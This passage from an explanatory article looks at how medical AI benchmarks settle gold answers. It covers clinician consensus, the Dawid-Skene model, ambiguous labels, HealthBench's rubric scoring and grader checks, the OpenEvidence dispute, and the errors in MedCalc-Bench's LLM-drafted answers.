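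Discussion probably helped because many signs of the disease are tiny. Microaneurysms, small bulges in the blood vessels, are easy to overlook, but a specialist who has spotted one can point it out to the others. If the three only voted, the two who missed it would prevail. Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade the same images, and a specialist examined why the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the specialists' consensus. Missed microaneurysms explained 69 of the 193 differences, and another 39 were due to artefacts, such as dust on the lens, that can look like disease. A majority vote of all six doctors found only 84.8% of the moderate or worse cases, fewer than a vote of the three specialists alone.

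These figures measure the specialists' votes against a consensus reached by the same specialists, as if that consensus were the truth. No second panel repeated the discussion to see whether it would reach the same grades, though Krause and colleagues recommend this as a next step. The specialists may sometimes have talked one another into seeing disease that wasn't there. But when one of them points out a bulge in a blood vessel, the others can check for themselves, so most of the changes were probably real corrections.

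The discussions also exposed gaps in the instructions. Some specialists had been using a wider area than others when deciding whether fatty deposits near the centre of the retina called for a referral. They agreed on one rule and reassessed the affected images. By the end, all three said they were grading more precisely than doctors do in everyday practice. A doctor whose grades differ from theirs is therefore not necessarily giving worse care.

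The choice of procedure affected how much the researchers' model appeared to improve. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, an earlier model scored 0.952 against the voted grades and 0.942 against the consensus, and the improved model scored 0.986 against both. The measured improvement was therefore nearly a quarter smaller against the voted grades than against the consensus.

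Discussion has its own weaknesses. The specialists discussed only images on which they had disagreed, so any bulge that all three had missed went uncorrected. A senior or confident colleague can also sway the group, as the Scottish mammogram readers' tendency to agree with more experienced colleagues suggests. One remedy is the Delphi technique, which *Utilizing a digital swarm intelligence platform to improve consensus among radiologists* (2021) lists among the common ways of reaching a consensus in medicine. Clinicians answer anonymously over several rounds, with a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Anonymity hides who is senior, although people may still change their answers to match the majority.

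Having clinicians discuss disputed answers until they agree sometimes changes almost nothing. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* (2020) compared two ways of settling disputes over which cells were dividing, a deciding vote by a third pathologist and a consensus reached by the original pathologists. The consensus version contained 30 more dividing cells, a difference of 0.22%, and programs trained and tested on the two versions performed equally well. A team could try both procedures on a small batch before committing its clinicians to hours of discussion.

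### Dropping the item

Some teams drop an item if its annotators cannot agree, as PubMedQA's student annotators did. The remaining gold answers are more reliable, but the benchmark is then a poor measure of how models perform on cases where clinicians disagree.

Elangovan and colleagues used a public set of 500 chest X-rays for which five radiologists had each judged whether various findings were present. They compared three other radiologists' judgments with the majority view of the five. The three averaged 95% accuracy when the five had been unanimous, but only 63% when the five had split three to two, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

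This is also a reason to separate disputed items from the rest. For pacemakers, tubes and other devices visible on the X-ray, the radiologists led GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 on the unanimous images by more than 22 points in F1, a measure that combines missed findings and false alarms. On the three-to-two splits, the models led by about 4 points. A single average over all the images would make the models look closer to the radiologists than they are on clear cases.

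Clinicians can disagree because a case is hard, even when they annotate carefully. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined skin images that both neural networks and expert dermatologists consistently misclassified. The dermatologists agreed with each other less on these images (Fleiss' kappa 0.275) than on ordinary ones (0.456), and image quality explained only part of the difficulty. Dropping such images from a benchmark would remove hard cases that doctors will see in the clinic.

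Leaving out cases for other reasons can make a test harder. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) used 78 of the 318 cases that three dermatologists had all considered gradable. The researchers could reconstruct each dermatologist's separate diagnoses from the published data only for those 78. These cases had more diagnoses each than the 240 left out, and the dermatologists were less confident about them. A team that drops items for any reason should compare them with the ones it keeps and publish both sets. If the only problem with an item is that clinicians disagree, it is better to keep it and score it separately.

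### The Dawid-Skene model

A vote gives every clinician the same weight, although some are more accurate than others. Measuring their accuracy requires the right answers, which the team is still trying to find. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both together. They developed the method for patient records, where many details may be wrong and the true values are unknown.

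Their model assumes that each item has one true answer, *k*, and that each clinician has fixed habits. One may be good at recognising sound gold answers but too ready to accept wrong ones, for example. The likelihood of all the recorded answers is

*L* = ∏ᵢ ∑ₖ π(*k*) ∏ⱼ θⱼ(*yᵢⱼ* | *k*)

Here *yᵢⱼ* is clinician *j*'s answer to item *i*, and π(*k*) is the share of items whose true answer is *k*. θⱼ(*y* | *k*) is the probability that clinician *j* answers *y* when the true answer is *k*. The method looks for the values of π and θ that make the recorded answers most likely. It usually starts from the share of votes for each answer and then alternates between two steps:

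1. Use the current error rates to calculate the probability that each answer is the true one: *Tᵢₖ* = π(*k*) ∏ⱼ θⱼ(*yᵢⱼ* | *k*) / ∑ₘ π(*m*) ∏ⱼ θⱼ(*yᵢⱼ* | *m*).
2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. θⱼ(*y* | *k*) is the sum of *Tᵢₖ* over the items to which clinician *j* answered *y*, divided by the sum over all the items that clinician answered. π(*k*) is the average of *Tᵢₖ*.

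For example, suppose three gold answers currently have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being sound. A clinician accepts the first two and rejects the third. The probabilities add up to 2.0 sound answers, of which the clinician accepted 1.7 (0.9 + 0.8), so the clinician's estimated rate of accepting sound answers becomes 85%. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

#### When one clinician outweighs two

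Suppose that one clinician, who is right 95% of the time, calls a gold answer wrong. Two others, who are each right 70% of the time, call it sound. A majority vote would keep the answer. Assume that their mistakes are independent and equally common in both directions. If the answer was as likely to be sound as wrong before anyone looked at it, the probability that it is sound is

(0.5 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.22

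The better clinician therefore outweighs the other two, and the model's result differs from the majority vote. But most gold answers are sound. If 90% of them are, replacing the two 0.5s with 0.9 and 0.1 gives a probability of about 72% that this answer is sound, which agrees with the vote. The model agrees with the vote whenever more than about 78% of gold answers are sound.

In MedQA, where Google's physicians unanimously judged 2.9% of gold answers wrong, the probability that the answer is right would be about 91%, so the model would keep it. But the chance that it is wrong would have risen from 2.9% to about 9%, which is a good reason to look the answer up whether or not the model keeps it.

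The result depends heavily on the assumption that the clinicians make independent mistakes. If the two weaker ones always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook, their matching judgments should count as one. If 90% of answers are sound, the probability then falls from 72% to about 53%.

Shared mistakes also distort the estimated error rates. If two of three clinicians follow an outdated rule, they will keep agreeing with each other, and the Dawid-Skene model will tend to estimate a higher error rate for the clinician who is up to date. In a small audit, a clinician may see only five or six wrong gold answers, which is very little evidence of how well they catch them. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* notes that majority voting is often a strong baseline against more complex methods. The Dawid-Skene model makes most sense when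 the same clinicians have each judged hundreds of items and the team can establish some of the answers independently, for instance with a formula.

### When adjudicators disagree

Adjudicators can disagree as much as the annotators whose disputes they settle. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied this with chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers first marked which sections contained factual errors. Cecil and Freedman then selected 834 sections for adjudication. The annotators had disagreed on 402 of these, and only GPT-5 had flagged an error in another 389.

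Two groups adjudicated all 834 sections. General practitioners first judged each section from their own knowledge, then read the comments from the annotators and GPT-5 and gave a final judgement. Professional fact-checkers also began with a first impression, but then had to find published evidence and compare it with the section and the comments.

The doctors reported an error in 65% of their initial judgements and in about 85% after reading the comments. Part of this increase came from the 12% of judgements in which they first said they would need to do some research, nearly all of which became reports of an error. In about another 22%, the doctors initially saw no error, and the comments changed their minds in about a third of these. Cecil and Freedman counted a section as wrong if the doctor reported an error at either stage, so the comments could not remove an error from the final label.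 The final figure is therefore probably somewhat too high. Cecil and Freedman also acknowledge that a persuasive but mistaken comment could have anchored some doctors.

Doctors and fact-checkers reached the same verdict on 73% of the sections. Only the doctors found an error in 17.9%, and only the fact-checkers did in 9.1%. Members of the same group also disagreed with each other. Two doctors agreed on 81% of the 114 sections that both had judged, and two fact-checkers agreed on 67% of another 203 sections. Since most sections contained errors, much of this agreement could be due to chance. The chance-corrected agreement between the two groups was only 0.18.

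Some of the disagreement may have been about what counts as an error. The original annotators did not have to check references or look for missing information, but the comments the adjudicators read sometimes covered both. A clearer definition of an error could settle such cases without further medical knowledge. The two groups also had different strengths. Fact-checkers are well placed to catch a wrong dose or a nonexistent citation, while a doctor may notice that a technically correct statement is dangerous for a particular patient.

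Even so, adjudication changed the benchmark greatly. Before it, there were only six sections in which all the annotators agreed there was an error. Only 2% of GPT-5's error reports were correct when judged against the sections on which the annotators were unanimous, compared with 90% once the doctors' rulings were included. The 90% is inflated because GPT-5's own reports helped decide which sections the doctors saw, but new runs of the same model still reached about 82%. A typical first-pass annotator had found only 21% of the errors, judged by the doctors' standard. When annotators agreed, it was mostly that a section had no error, so a vote among them would have labelled hardly any errors.

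### Keeping the whole range of answers

Every procedure so far ends with a single answer and discards the rest. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, argue that this makes models look better than they are. They studied photographs of skin conditions, with 419 possible diagnoses. In one case, six dermatologists gave the following diagnoses, in order of likelihood:

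| Dermatologist | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical naevus | – |
| 3 | Haemangioma | Melanocytic naevus, melanoma or bruising | – |
| 4 | Haemangioma, melanoma or skin tag | – | – |
| 5 | Melanoma | – | – |
| 6 | Haemangioma | Melanoma | Melanocytic naevus |

The usual way to combine dermatologists' ranked lists of diagnoses gives one point to a first choice, half a point to a second and a third of a point to a third, and divides the points equally between tied diagnoses. In this case, haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, gets 33% of the points, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer, gets 27%. A benchmark with one gold answer would therefore record haemangioma, although five dermatologists mentioned melanoma and only four mentioned haemangioma.

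The result also depends on who was on the panel. These six dermatologists could form 20 different panels of three. Under the same points system, haemangioma wins in 10 of those panels, melanoma wins in 8, and the other 2 end in ties. All 8 panels that choose melanoma include the fifth dermatologist.

Stutz and colleagues describe two models that each suggested three diagnoses for this case. Both included haemangioma, so both would be right according to the single gold answer, but only one included melanoma. To compare them, the researchers used a statistical model to simulate many sets of diagnosis probabilities consistent with the dermatologists' answers. The leading diagnosis was sometimes haemangioma and sometimes melanoma. The model that left out melanoma included the leading diagnosis in 52% or 70% of simulations, depending on the statistical method, and the other model did so in 99%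 or 100%.

The leading diagnosis was substantially uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases in the full dataset. Across 1,000 simulations, a model's measured accuracy varied by up to 4% between the best and worst simulations. A simpler way to get such a range is to resample the dermatologists. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, suggest drawing new panels from the original annotators, with repeats allowed. Google later used similar committees for MedQA.

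A 2% difference between two models can be meaningful even when each model's scores span a range of 4%, because each simulation tests both models against the same answers. One model could be ahead in nearly every simulation even if both scores vary. Evaluators should count how often each model comes out ahead instead of checking whether the two ranges overlap.

The second paper shows a practical problem with keeping only the winning answer. Some medical models list possible diagnoses, and the list is meant to include the right one at a chosen rate. When Stutz, Roy and colleagues used voted answers to aim for a rate of 72%, the lists included the experts' diagnoses less often than intended, by an average of 10%. A doctor relying on such a list would think it was more complete than it was.

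#### The case for one answer

A score needs a rule for marking an answer right or wrong, and a doctor has to decide whether to treat the patient. *The problem with the ‘truth’*, a paper on diagnosing endometriosis, acknowledges that medicine is most comfortable with a confirmed diagnosis. It still recommends labels that express likelihood, because scans, surgical reports and tissue samples often conflict.

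Doctors can sometimes act without settling on a single diagnosis, though. If melanoma is a serious possibility, the sensible next step is usually a biopsy, even if haemangioma is slightly more likely. The dermatologists who could not agree on what the growth was might well have agreed to biopsy it. A benchmark team can often make a disputed item sound by changing the question to what the doctor should do next.

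A distribution of opinions can also mislead. The 27% for melanoma is a share of the dermatologists' points, and the patient's actual chance of having cancer could be much higher or lower. Stutz and colleagues' method requires users to set how much to trust the annotators, and this setting affects the scores but has no clearly correct value. If all the annotators make the same mistake, the distribution will show strong agreement on a wrong answer.

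A single answer is better when there is a fact to look up or a formula to apply. If two of five clinicians wrongly said that the ninth cranial nerve controls chewing, a model should not get 40% of a point for agreeing with them. If clinicians split because an ECG is missing, the item needs repair or a gold answer of abstention, since the spread of answers only reflects how people guess. A distribution of answers suits items on which well-informed clinicians still differ after seeing the same evidence and one another's reasons. Stutz and colleagues discussed some of their most uncertain cases with two dermatologists and attributed most of the disagreement to inconclusive images or missing information, and only a little to annotators' mistakes. Some of those cases need more information, and the rest are good candidates for keeping several answers.

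As a compromise, Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for items with high and low agreement, which is easy to add to an ordinary benchmark. Each item keeps one gold answer, and readers can see how much of a model's score comes from questions on which the experts were divided. Five independent answers per item are enough to separate unanimous decisions from four-to-one and three-to-two splits, whereas with only two clinicians and an adjudicator, every disputed item looks equally close.

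## Physician-written criteria for open-ended answers

Clinicians can vote on a diagnosis, but advice to a worried parent is harder to settle this way because two good replies may share hardly a sentence. Clinicians can still agree on narrower points, such as whether a reply tells the parent to have the child seen today. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, bases its scores on such judgements.

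### How criteria become a score

Each HealthBench conversation has its own criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Positive points reward something a good reply should do, and negative points penalise an error or a danger. OpenAI used a second language model, GPT-4.1, as the grader. It is given the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and classifies whether the reply meets that criterion.

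Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, who adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan, set out the formula. The score for one conversation is

*S* = (sum of the points of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

A model's overall score is the average over conversations, and an average below zero counts as zero.

In an invented example, a parent writes that their two-month-old has a temperature of 38.5 °C. The conversation has five criteria for grading answers, and two models reply.

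| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Says a doctor must see the baby today | +9 | Met | Met |
| Lists signs that call for an ambulance | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Explains how to spot dehydration | +4 | Met | Not met |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Met | Met |
| Suggests giving aspirin | −8 | Met | Not met |
| Points | | 12 | 11 |
| Score (out of 20 positive points) | | 0.60 | 0.55 |

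For the last criterion, "met" means that the reply made the mistake. Aspirin can cause a rare but life-threatening illness in children, yet reply A outscores the shorter, safer reply B because its extra advice earns more points than the penalty removes. A reply that suggested aspirin in plain language and did nothing else would score −0.30.

An average score therefore does not show how often a model gave dangerous advice. Hisada and colleagues counted the heavy penalties (−8 to −10 points) separately. The leading commercial models received 34 to 42 of them, while smaller open and Japanese models received 74 to 95.

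A minimum standard is another way to limit compensation. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese cases and gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10. This stops a model from earning points for a few scattered correct remarks. But all the criteria count equally and none has a penalty, so the rule would not catch the aspirin either.

The threshold of 10 came from physicians' own replies to 285 cases, which met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria. Physicians also score poorly on HealthBench. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test, cites the original paper's finding that physicians averaged 0.13 without AI and 0.48 with access to OpenAI's models of April 2025, which scored 0.49 on their own. Doctors presumably leave out much that they consider unnecessary, whereas the criteria list everything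 an ideal reply would contain, so a reply can score low because it is brief, not only because it is bad.

Long checklists are probably not the only reason models do well. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians compared replies directly and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's above those of physicians with unlimited time and internet access. But OpenAI was testing its own model, and physicians may also prefer longer replies.

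### Faults in the criteria

OpenAI has physicians review example replies, describe what a good reply would do and point out failures. It then turns their comments into criteria. In HealthBench, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% context awareness (such as asking for missing information), 8% communication quality and 4% following the user's instructions.

*GAPS* (2025) proposes generating criteria from guidelines instead, objecting that physicians set the points without a transparent rationale or a formal link to medical evidence. This is a fair criticism of the weights. In the example above, giving the aspirin −10 instead of −8 would have put reply B ahead.

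Criteria can be wrong, just as gold answers can. Hisada and colleagues had Japanese physicians review the criteria they adapted, and more than a third of the problems they corrected came from the original HealthBench. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions, evidently because someone had entered the wrong sign. The criteria for another conversation awarded 7 points for stopping a medicine and also deducted 10 for it. The grader cannot detect such a contradiction because it receives only one criterion at a time. The review also found duplicates, unfinished sentences and claims with weak evidence.

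Some criteria are correct in only one country. In a conversation about chest pain, the original criteria called for Brazilian emergency numbers. A reply from Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, the Japanese number. It scored 0.51 under the translated criteria and 0.84 under the criteria adapted for Japan. Adapting the criteria changed the ranking of the 18 models little, so the errors would have been hard to spot from a leaderboard.

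The criteria in OpenAI's successor benchmark, *HealthBench Professional*, go through more review. The benchmark consists of physicians' conversations with ChatGPT about patient care, documentation and medical research. At least three physicians write the criteria for each conversation and revise them over three phases of adjudication. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, physicians' own replies scored 43.7, and replies from GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0.

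### The 34 consensus criteria

Most HealthBench criteria depend on the judgement of whoever wrote them. The exceptions are 34 consensus criteria, which cover important behaviour that recurs across conversations, such as referring emergencies. AINews reports that a consensus criterion applies to a conversation only if a majority of several physicians judged it appropriate. According to a chart from OpenAI, the minimum was two physicians, and when there were only two, both had to agree. The resulting subset, HealthBench Consensus, has 3,671 conversations.

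This check tests whether a criterion applies to a conversation, but not whether physicians will agree that a given reply meets it. Two doctors can both want a reply to "express uncertainty where appropriate" and still disagree about whether one cautious sentence is enough.

The consensus criteria also make it harder to tell models apart. In OpenAI's 2025 results, GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the full benchmark and GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 67.2%, but on the consensus subset they scored 88.7% and 95.7%.

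### Checking the grader against physicians

To test the grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met the consensus criteria, then compared GPT-4.1's judgements with theirs. According to the summary in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), agreement ranged from 55% to 75% both between physicians and between the model and physicians, and GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709.

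Macro F1 gives equal weight to the criteria that a reply met and those it did not. For each of the two verdicts,

*F1* = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of times the grader and the physician both gave that verdict, *FP* the number of times only the grader gave it, and *FN* the number of times only the physician did. Macro F1 is the average of the two results. The average matters because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. A grader that marked everything as met would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be about 0.44.

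The following invented counts give the same macro F1 as GPT-4.1's.

| | Grader says met | Grader says not met | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Physician says met | 68 | 9 | 77 |
| Physician says not met | 11 | 12 | 23 |

This grader agrees with the physician on 80 of 100 judgements but identifies only 12 of the 23 that the physician marked "not met". Its *F1* is 0.872 for "met" and 0.545 for "not met", which average 0.709.

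The range of 55% to 75% is close to the macro F1 between physicians, which ran from 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's seven themes. It is probably not raw agreement, because Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 19% to 30% of cases in each theme, which puts raw agreement at 70% or higher.

#### What "as good as another physician" means

On the consensus criteria, GPT-4.1 matches a physician's judgements about as well as another physician does. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.672 for the physicians on the same data, so GPT-4.1 did slightly better than the average physician. This justifies using it as a grader where the alternative is a single doctor's opinion.

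It does not show that the grader is usually right about failures, since physicians may also be poor at recognising them, or that the grader's mistakes are harmless. Different physicians' biases partly cancel out over thousands of judgements, but a single grader applies the same biases to every reply. If it scores long answers too highly, every model that writes at length will get an inflated score, and a larger test will not correct the error.

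The check also leaves out the criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, which make up nearly all of HealthBench. In *MeditronFO*, the grader, Gemma 4 31B, reached a macro F1 of 0.698 on the consensus criteria, also above the physicians' 0.672, but it was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria. Two graders can therefore both pass OpenAI's check and still give different scores.

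For this reason, results from different graders are not comparable. Inspect Evals reran 250 conversations from the consensus subset with the cheaper GPT-4o mini as grader. OpenAI's o1 failed 20.1% of the criteria, compared with 8% in the original paper. The standard error was about 2 percentage points, so the choice of conversations is unlikely to explain the gap.

Some later projects have tested their graders on case-specific criteria. Hisada and colleagues had two physicians judge the same replies, and the physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements. The best grader reached a macro F1 of 0.851 against the final, adjudicated judgements, compared with 0.756 between the two physicians. As with MedQADE, this comparison favours the model, because an adjudicated standard is easier to match than one person's view. The grader also changed its verdict 7.3% of the time when it judged the same reply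 against an identical criterion again.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets a pass mark for its grader in advance. Three senior physicians judged replies to 159 items without seeing one another's verdicts or the grader's, and their majority verdict was the standard. The grader passes if its macro F1 is no lower than the physicians' lower quartile, or if its confidence interval includes their average. With only three physicians, a grader could pass while matching the majority less well than two of them. However, each physician's own vote counts toward the majority, which makes the comparison harder for the grader.

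### Why physicians disagree about the same reply

Borgohain and Mariathas used OpenAI's published data to look for the sources of disagreement between physicians. The data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one consensus criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

The researchers recorded each judgement as 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", then estimated how much of the variation came from the physician and how much from the criterion.

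| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The small physician share means that few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest overall. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion share means that replies meet some criteria more often than others. It is a poor measure of disagreement, because physicians can agree that a criterion is hard to meet. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement directly, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it.

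#### The leftover 81.8%

The leftover share does not measure how ambiguous medicine is, and Borgohain and Mariathas do not claim that it does. But they treat all of it as noise in physicians' judgements, which overstates the noise. Their model has no term for the quality of the reply, so if one reply clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, the difference goes into the leftover share even when every physician agrees about both.

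The published figures allow a rough correction. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no judgements the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or 0.11. Subtracting this and the 0.0286 due to the criterion from the total variance of 0.1807 leaves about 0.042. So about 23% of the variation seems to come from differences between replies that physicians agree about. Disagreement on particular cases then accounts for a little under 60% of the variation, rather than 81.8%.

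Even that smaller share is not all due to ambiguity. About 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, and when two graders disagree, there is no way to tell from their grades whether the case is ambiguous or one of them made a mistake. Pairs would disagree on 22.5% of cases if 45% of cases were so unclear that each physician's grade was effectively a coin toss, and the rest were perfectly clear. They would disagree just as often if every case had a clear answer and each physician independently got 12.9% of them wrong.

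The same physician might also judge a case differently on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examining breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that such inconsistency could account for 20% to 40% of the leftover share, but no physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice.

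#### Missing information and real uncertainty

The most useful finding comes from a subset of 8,526 cases. Physicians had separately labelled the conversations by whether they involved uncertainty and whether more information could have reduced it.

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
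| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Missing context or ambiguous wording was associated with 2.55 times the odds of disagreement between physicians, or about twice the rate. Real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, possibly because physicians who do not know the answer can still agree that a reply should admit the uncertainty. If the user has left out the patient's age or medicines, each physician may assume different details and so judge the reply for a different patient.

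The labels do not prove that missing information causes the disagreement, because conversations with missing context also tend to have different criteria, such as whether the reply asks the right questions. Context seeking had the highest disagreement of the seven themes, at 30.0%. Borgohain and Mariathas report no adjustment for these differences in criteria. The labels explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so complete questions would help but leave most of the disagreement in place.

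Other attempts to predict disagreement did worse. A model that used features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a passage as a list of numbers, did no better than guessing. Physicians did not seem to agree more within their own specialty, but this test was weak because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they had judged.

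An organiser could learn more by giving a sample of cases to five or more physicians, and by having some physicians judge the same cases again a few weeks later to see how often they contradict themselves.

### The OpenEvidence dispute

In June 2026, Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* in *Nature Medicine*. They compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools made for clinicians, on tests that included 500 MedQA questions and 500 HealthBench conversations. They also collected 100 real questions from clinicians at their own hospital system, NYU Langone, and had 12 physicians rate the replies without knowing which system had written them. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the HealthBench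 scores, and the *Peer Review File* (2026) gives the physicians' ratings.

| System | HealthBench | Physicians' rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 |

OpenEvidence responded in a LinkedIn post, quoted in Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, that HealthBench scores replies "largely based on arbitrary/subjective stylistic choices". It gave an example in which its tool scored 20% worse for leaving out a particular email header. It also argued that the general models had already seen the benchmark questions and answers.

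Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the company went further in a letter to the journal, calling for a retraction and an apology. The company accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, saying that they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that it had refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the journal required. UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that others could not reproduce it and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard.

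#### How much is style

Judging by the number of criteria, "largely" is wrong. Communication quality and instruction following make up 12% of HealthBench's criteria. If they account for a similar share of the points, a tool that failed all of them would lose about 12 percentage points, but OpenEvidence was 14.4 points behind Claude and 25.4 behind GPT-5.2. This is only a rough limit, since penalties could subtract more points and the 500 conversations may have had a different mix of criteria.

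The complaint is stronger if style includes length, because completeness, the largest category, favours a model that covers every point over a reference tool that gives a busy doctor a short answer. A single formatting criterion can also matter a great deal in one conversation, as the email example suggests. Whether that criterion was unreasonable depends on what the user asked for.

One of the journal's reviewers raised a different problem, "epistemic circularity", because OpenAI had made the benchmark, the original grader (GPT-4.1) and one of the models under test. The researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of three graders, but these were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three models that came out ahead. GPT-5.2 led Gemini by 8.7 points on HealthBench but not in the physicians' ratings. This would be expected if OpenAI's models have an advantage on OpenAI's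 test, though the two sets of questions also differed.

The physicians' ratings are better evidence, and they also favour the general models. The researchers added them after the first round of peer review, as is normal when reviewers ask for another test, though OpenEvidence presents the late addition as a weakness. The questions had never been public, so no model could have memorised them. The physicians agreed poorly on individual replies, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 to 0.20. But each system's average is based on 300 ratings, and all 12 physicians ranked the general models above the two clinical tools.

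Those ratings do not fully resolve the question of style. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. The physicians found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that overall ratings favour general models because they are more fluent. The questions may also have suited GPT models, since they came from clinicians who were already using a GPT system.

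A later preprint found OpenEvidence ahead, but the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians who rated the replies. One of the *Nature Medicine* reviewers had suggested matching the replies for length and format. An independent team could match replies this way on new questions and have physicians score accuracy and safety separately from clarity.

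## Gold answers drafted or checked by language models

In HealthBench, physicians write the criteria and a language model applies them. Some benchmark makers also have models write the gold answers, mainly because physicians' time is expensive. MedCalc-Bench, the set of clinical calculations released in 2024, had 11,100 items, 1,047 for testing and the rest for training. If each item took five minutes, one physician would need 925 hours to read them once. Benchmarks also have to get harder as models improve, and harder items take experts longer. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, who audited MedCalc-Bench in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, therefore consider help from models increasingly necessary.

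Using a language model to draft gold answers is circular, because one model's answers become the standard for judging others. If the drafting model gets a quarter of the items wrong and nobody corrects them, a model that makes no mistakes will score 75%, while one that repeats the drafting model's answers will score 100%. Newer models lose points for answering correctly where the drafting model was wrong, and developers who train on its answers train their own models to repeat its mistakes. Human review is meant to catch these mistakes, but many errors in MedCalc-Bench survived it.

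### How MedCalc-Bench got its gold answers

Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MedCalc-Bench*, started from more than 180,000 public patient notes and 55 popular clinical calculators.

1. GPT-3.5 looked for notes that suited each calculator.
2. GPT-4 extracted the values that the calculator needs, such as age, laboratory results and diagnoses.
3. Medical professionals verified and corrected the extracted values.
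4. A script for each calculator turned the values into a gold answer with a worked explanation.

This produced no usable notes for 21 calculators, so the team generated notes from templates for 10 of them and clinicians wrote notes for the other 11. Each of these 21 calculators has 20 notes, so 420 of the 1,047 test items have invented notes and the other 627 have notes from existing collections.

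### Three errors in the gold answers

Ye and colleagues found three recurring types of error, which arise at different steps.

The mix-up of haemoglobin and albumin is an extraction error. The patient was a man with dangerously acidic blood, and the question asked for his anion gap, a measure of unexplained acid, corrected for the protein albumin. The note gives no albumin value. GPT-4 used his haemoglobin of 17.1 instead, a level that albumin cannot reach in a living person. The usual formula then gives

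(136 − 101 − 5) + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75

The first bracket, sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate, comes to 30, which is far above normal and fits a very ill patient. The gold answer of −2.75 makes no medical sense, and the clinically correct response is to abstain.

The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how conscious a patient is, counts one value twice. This programming error inflates the score even if GPT-4 read the note correctly.

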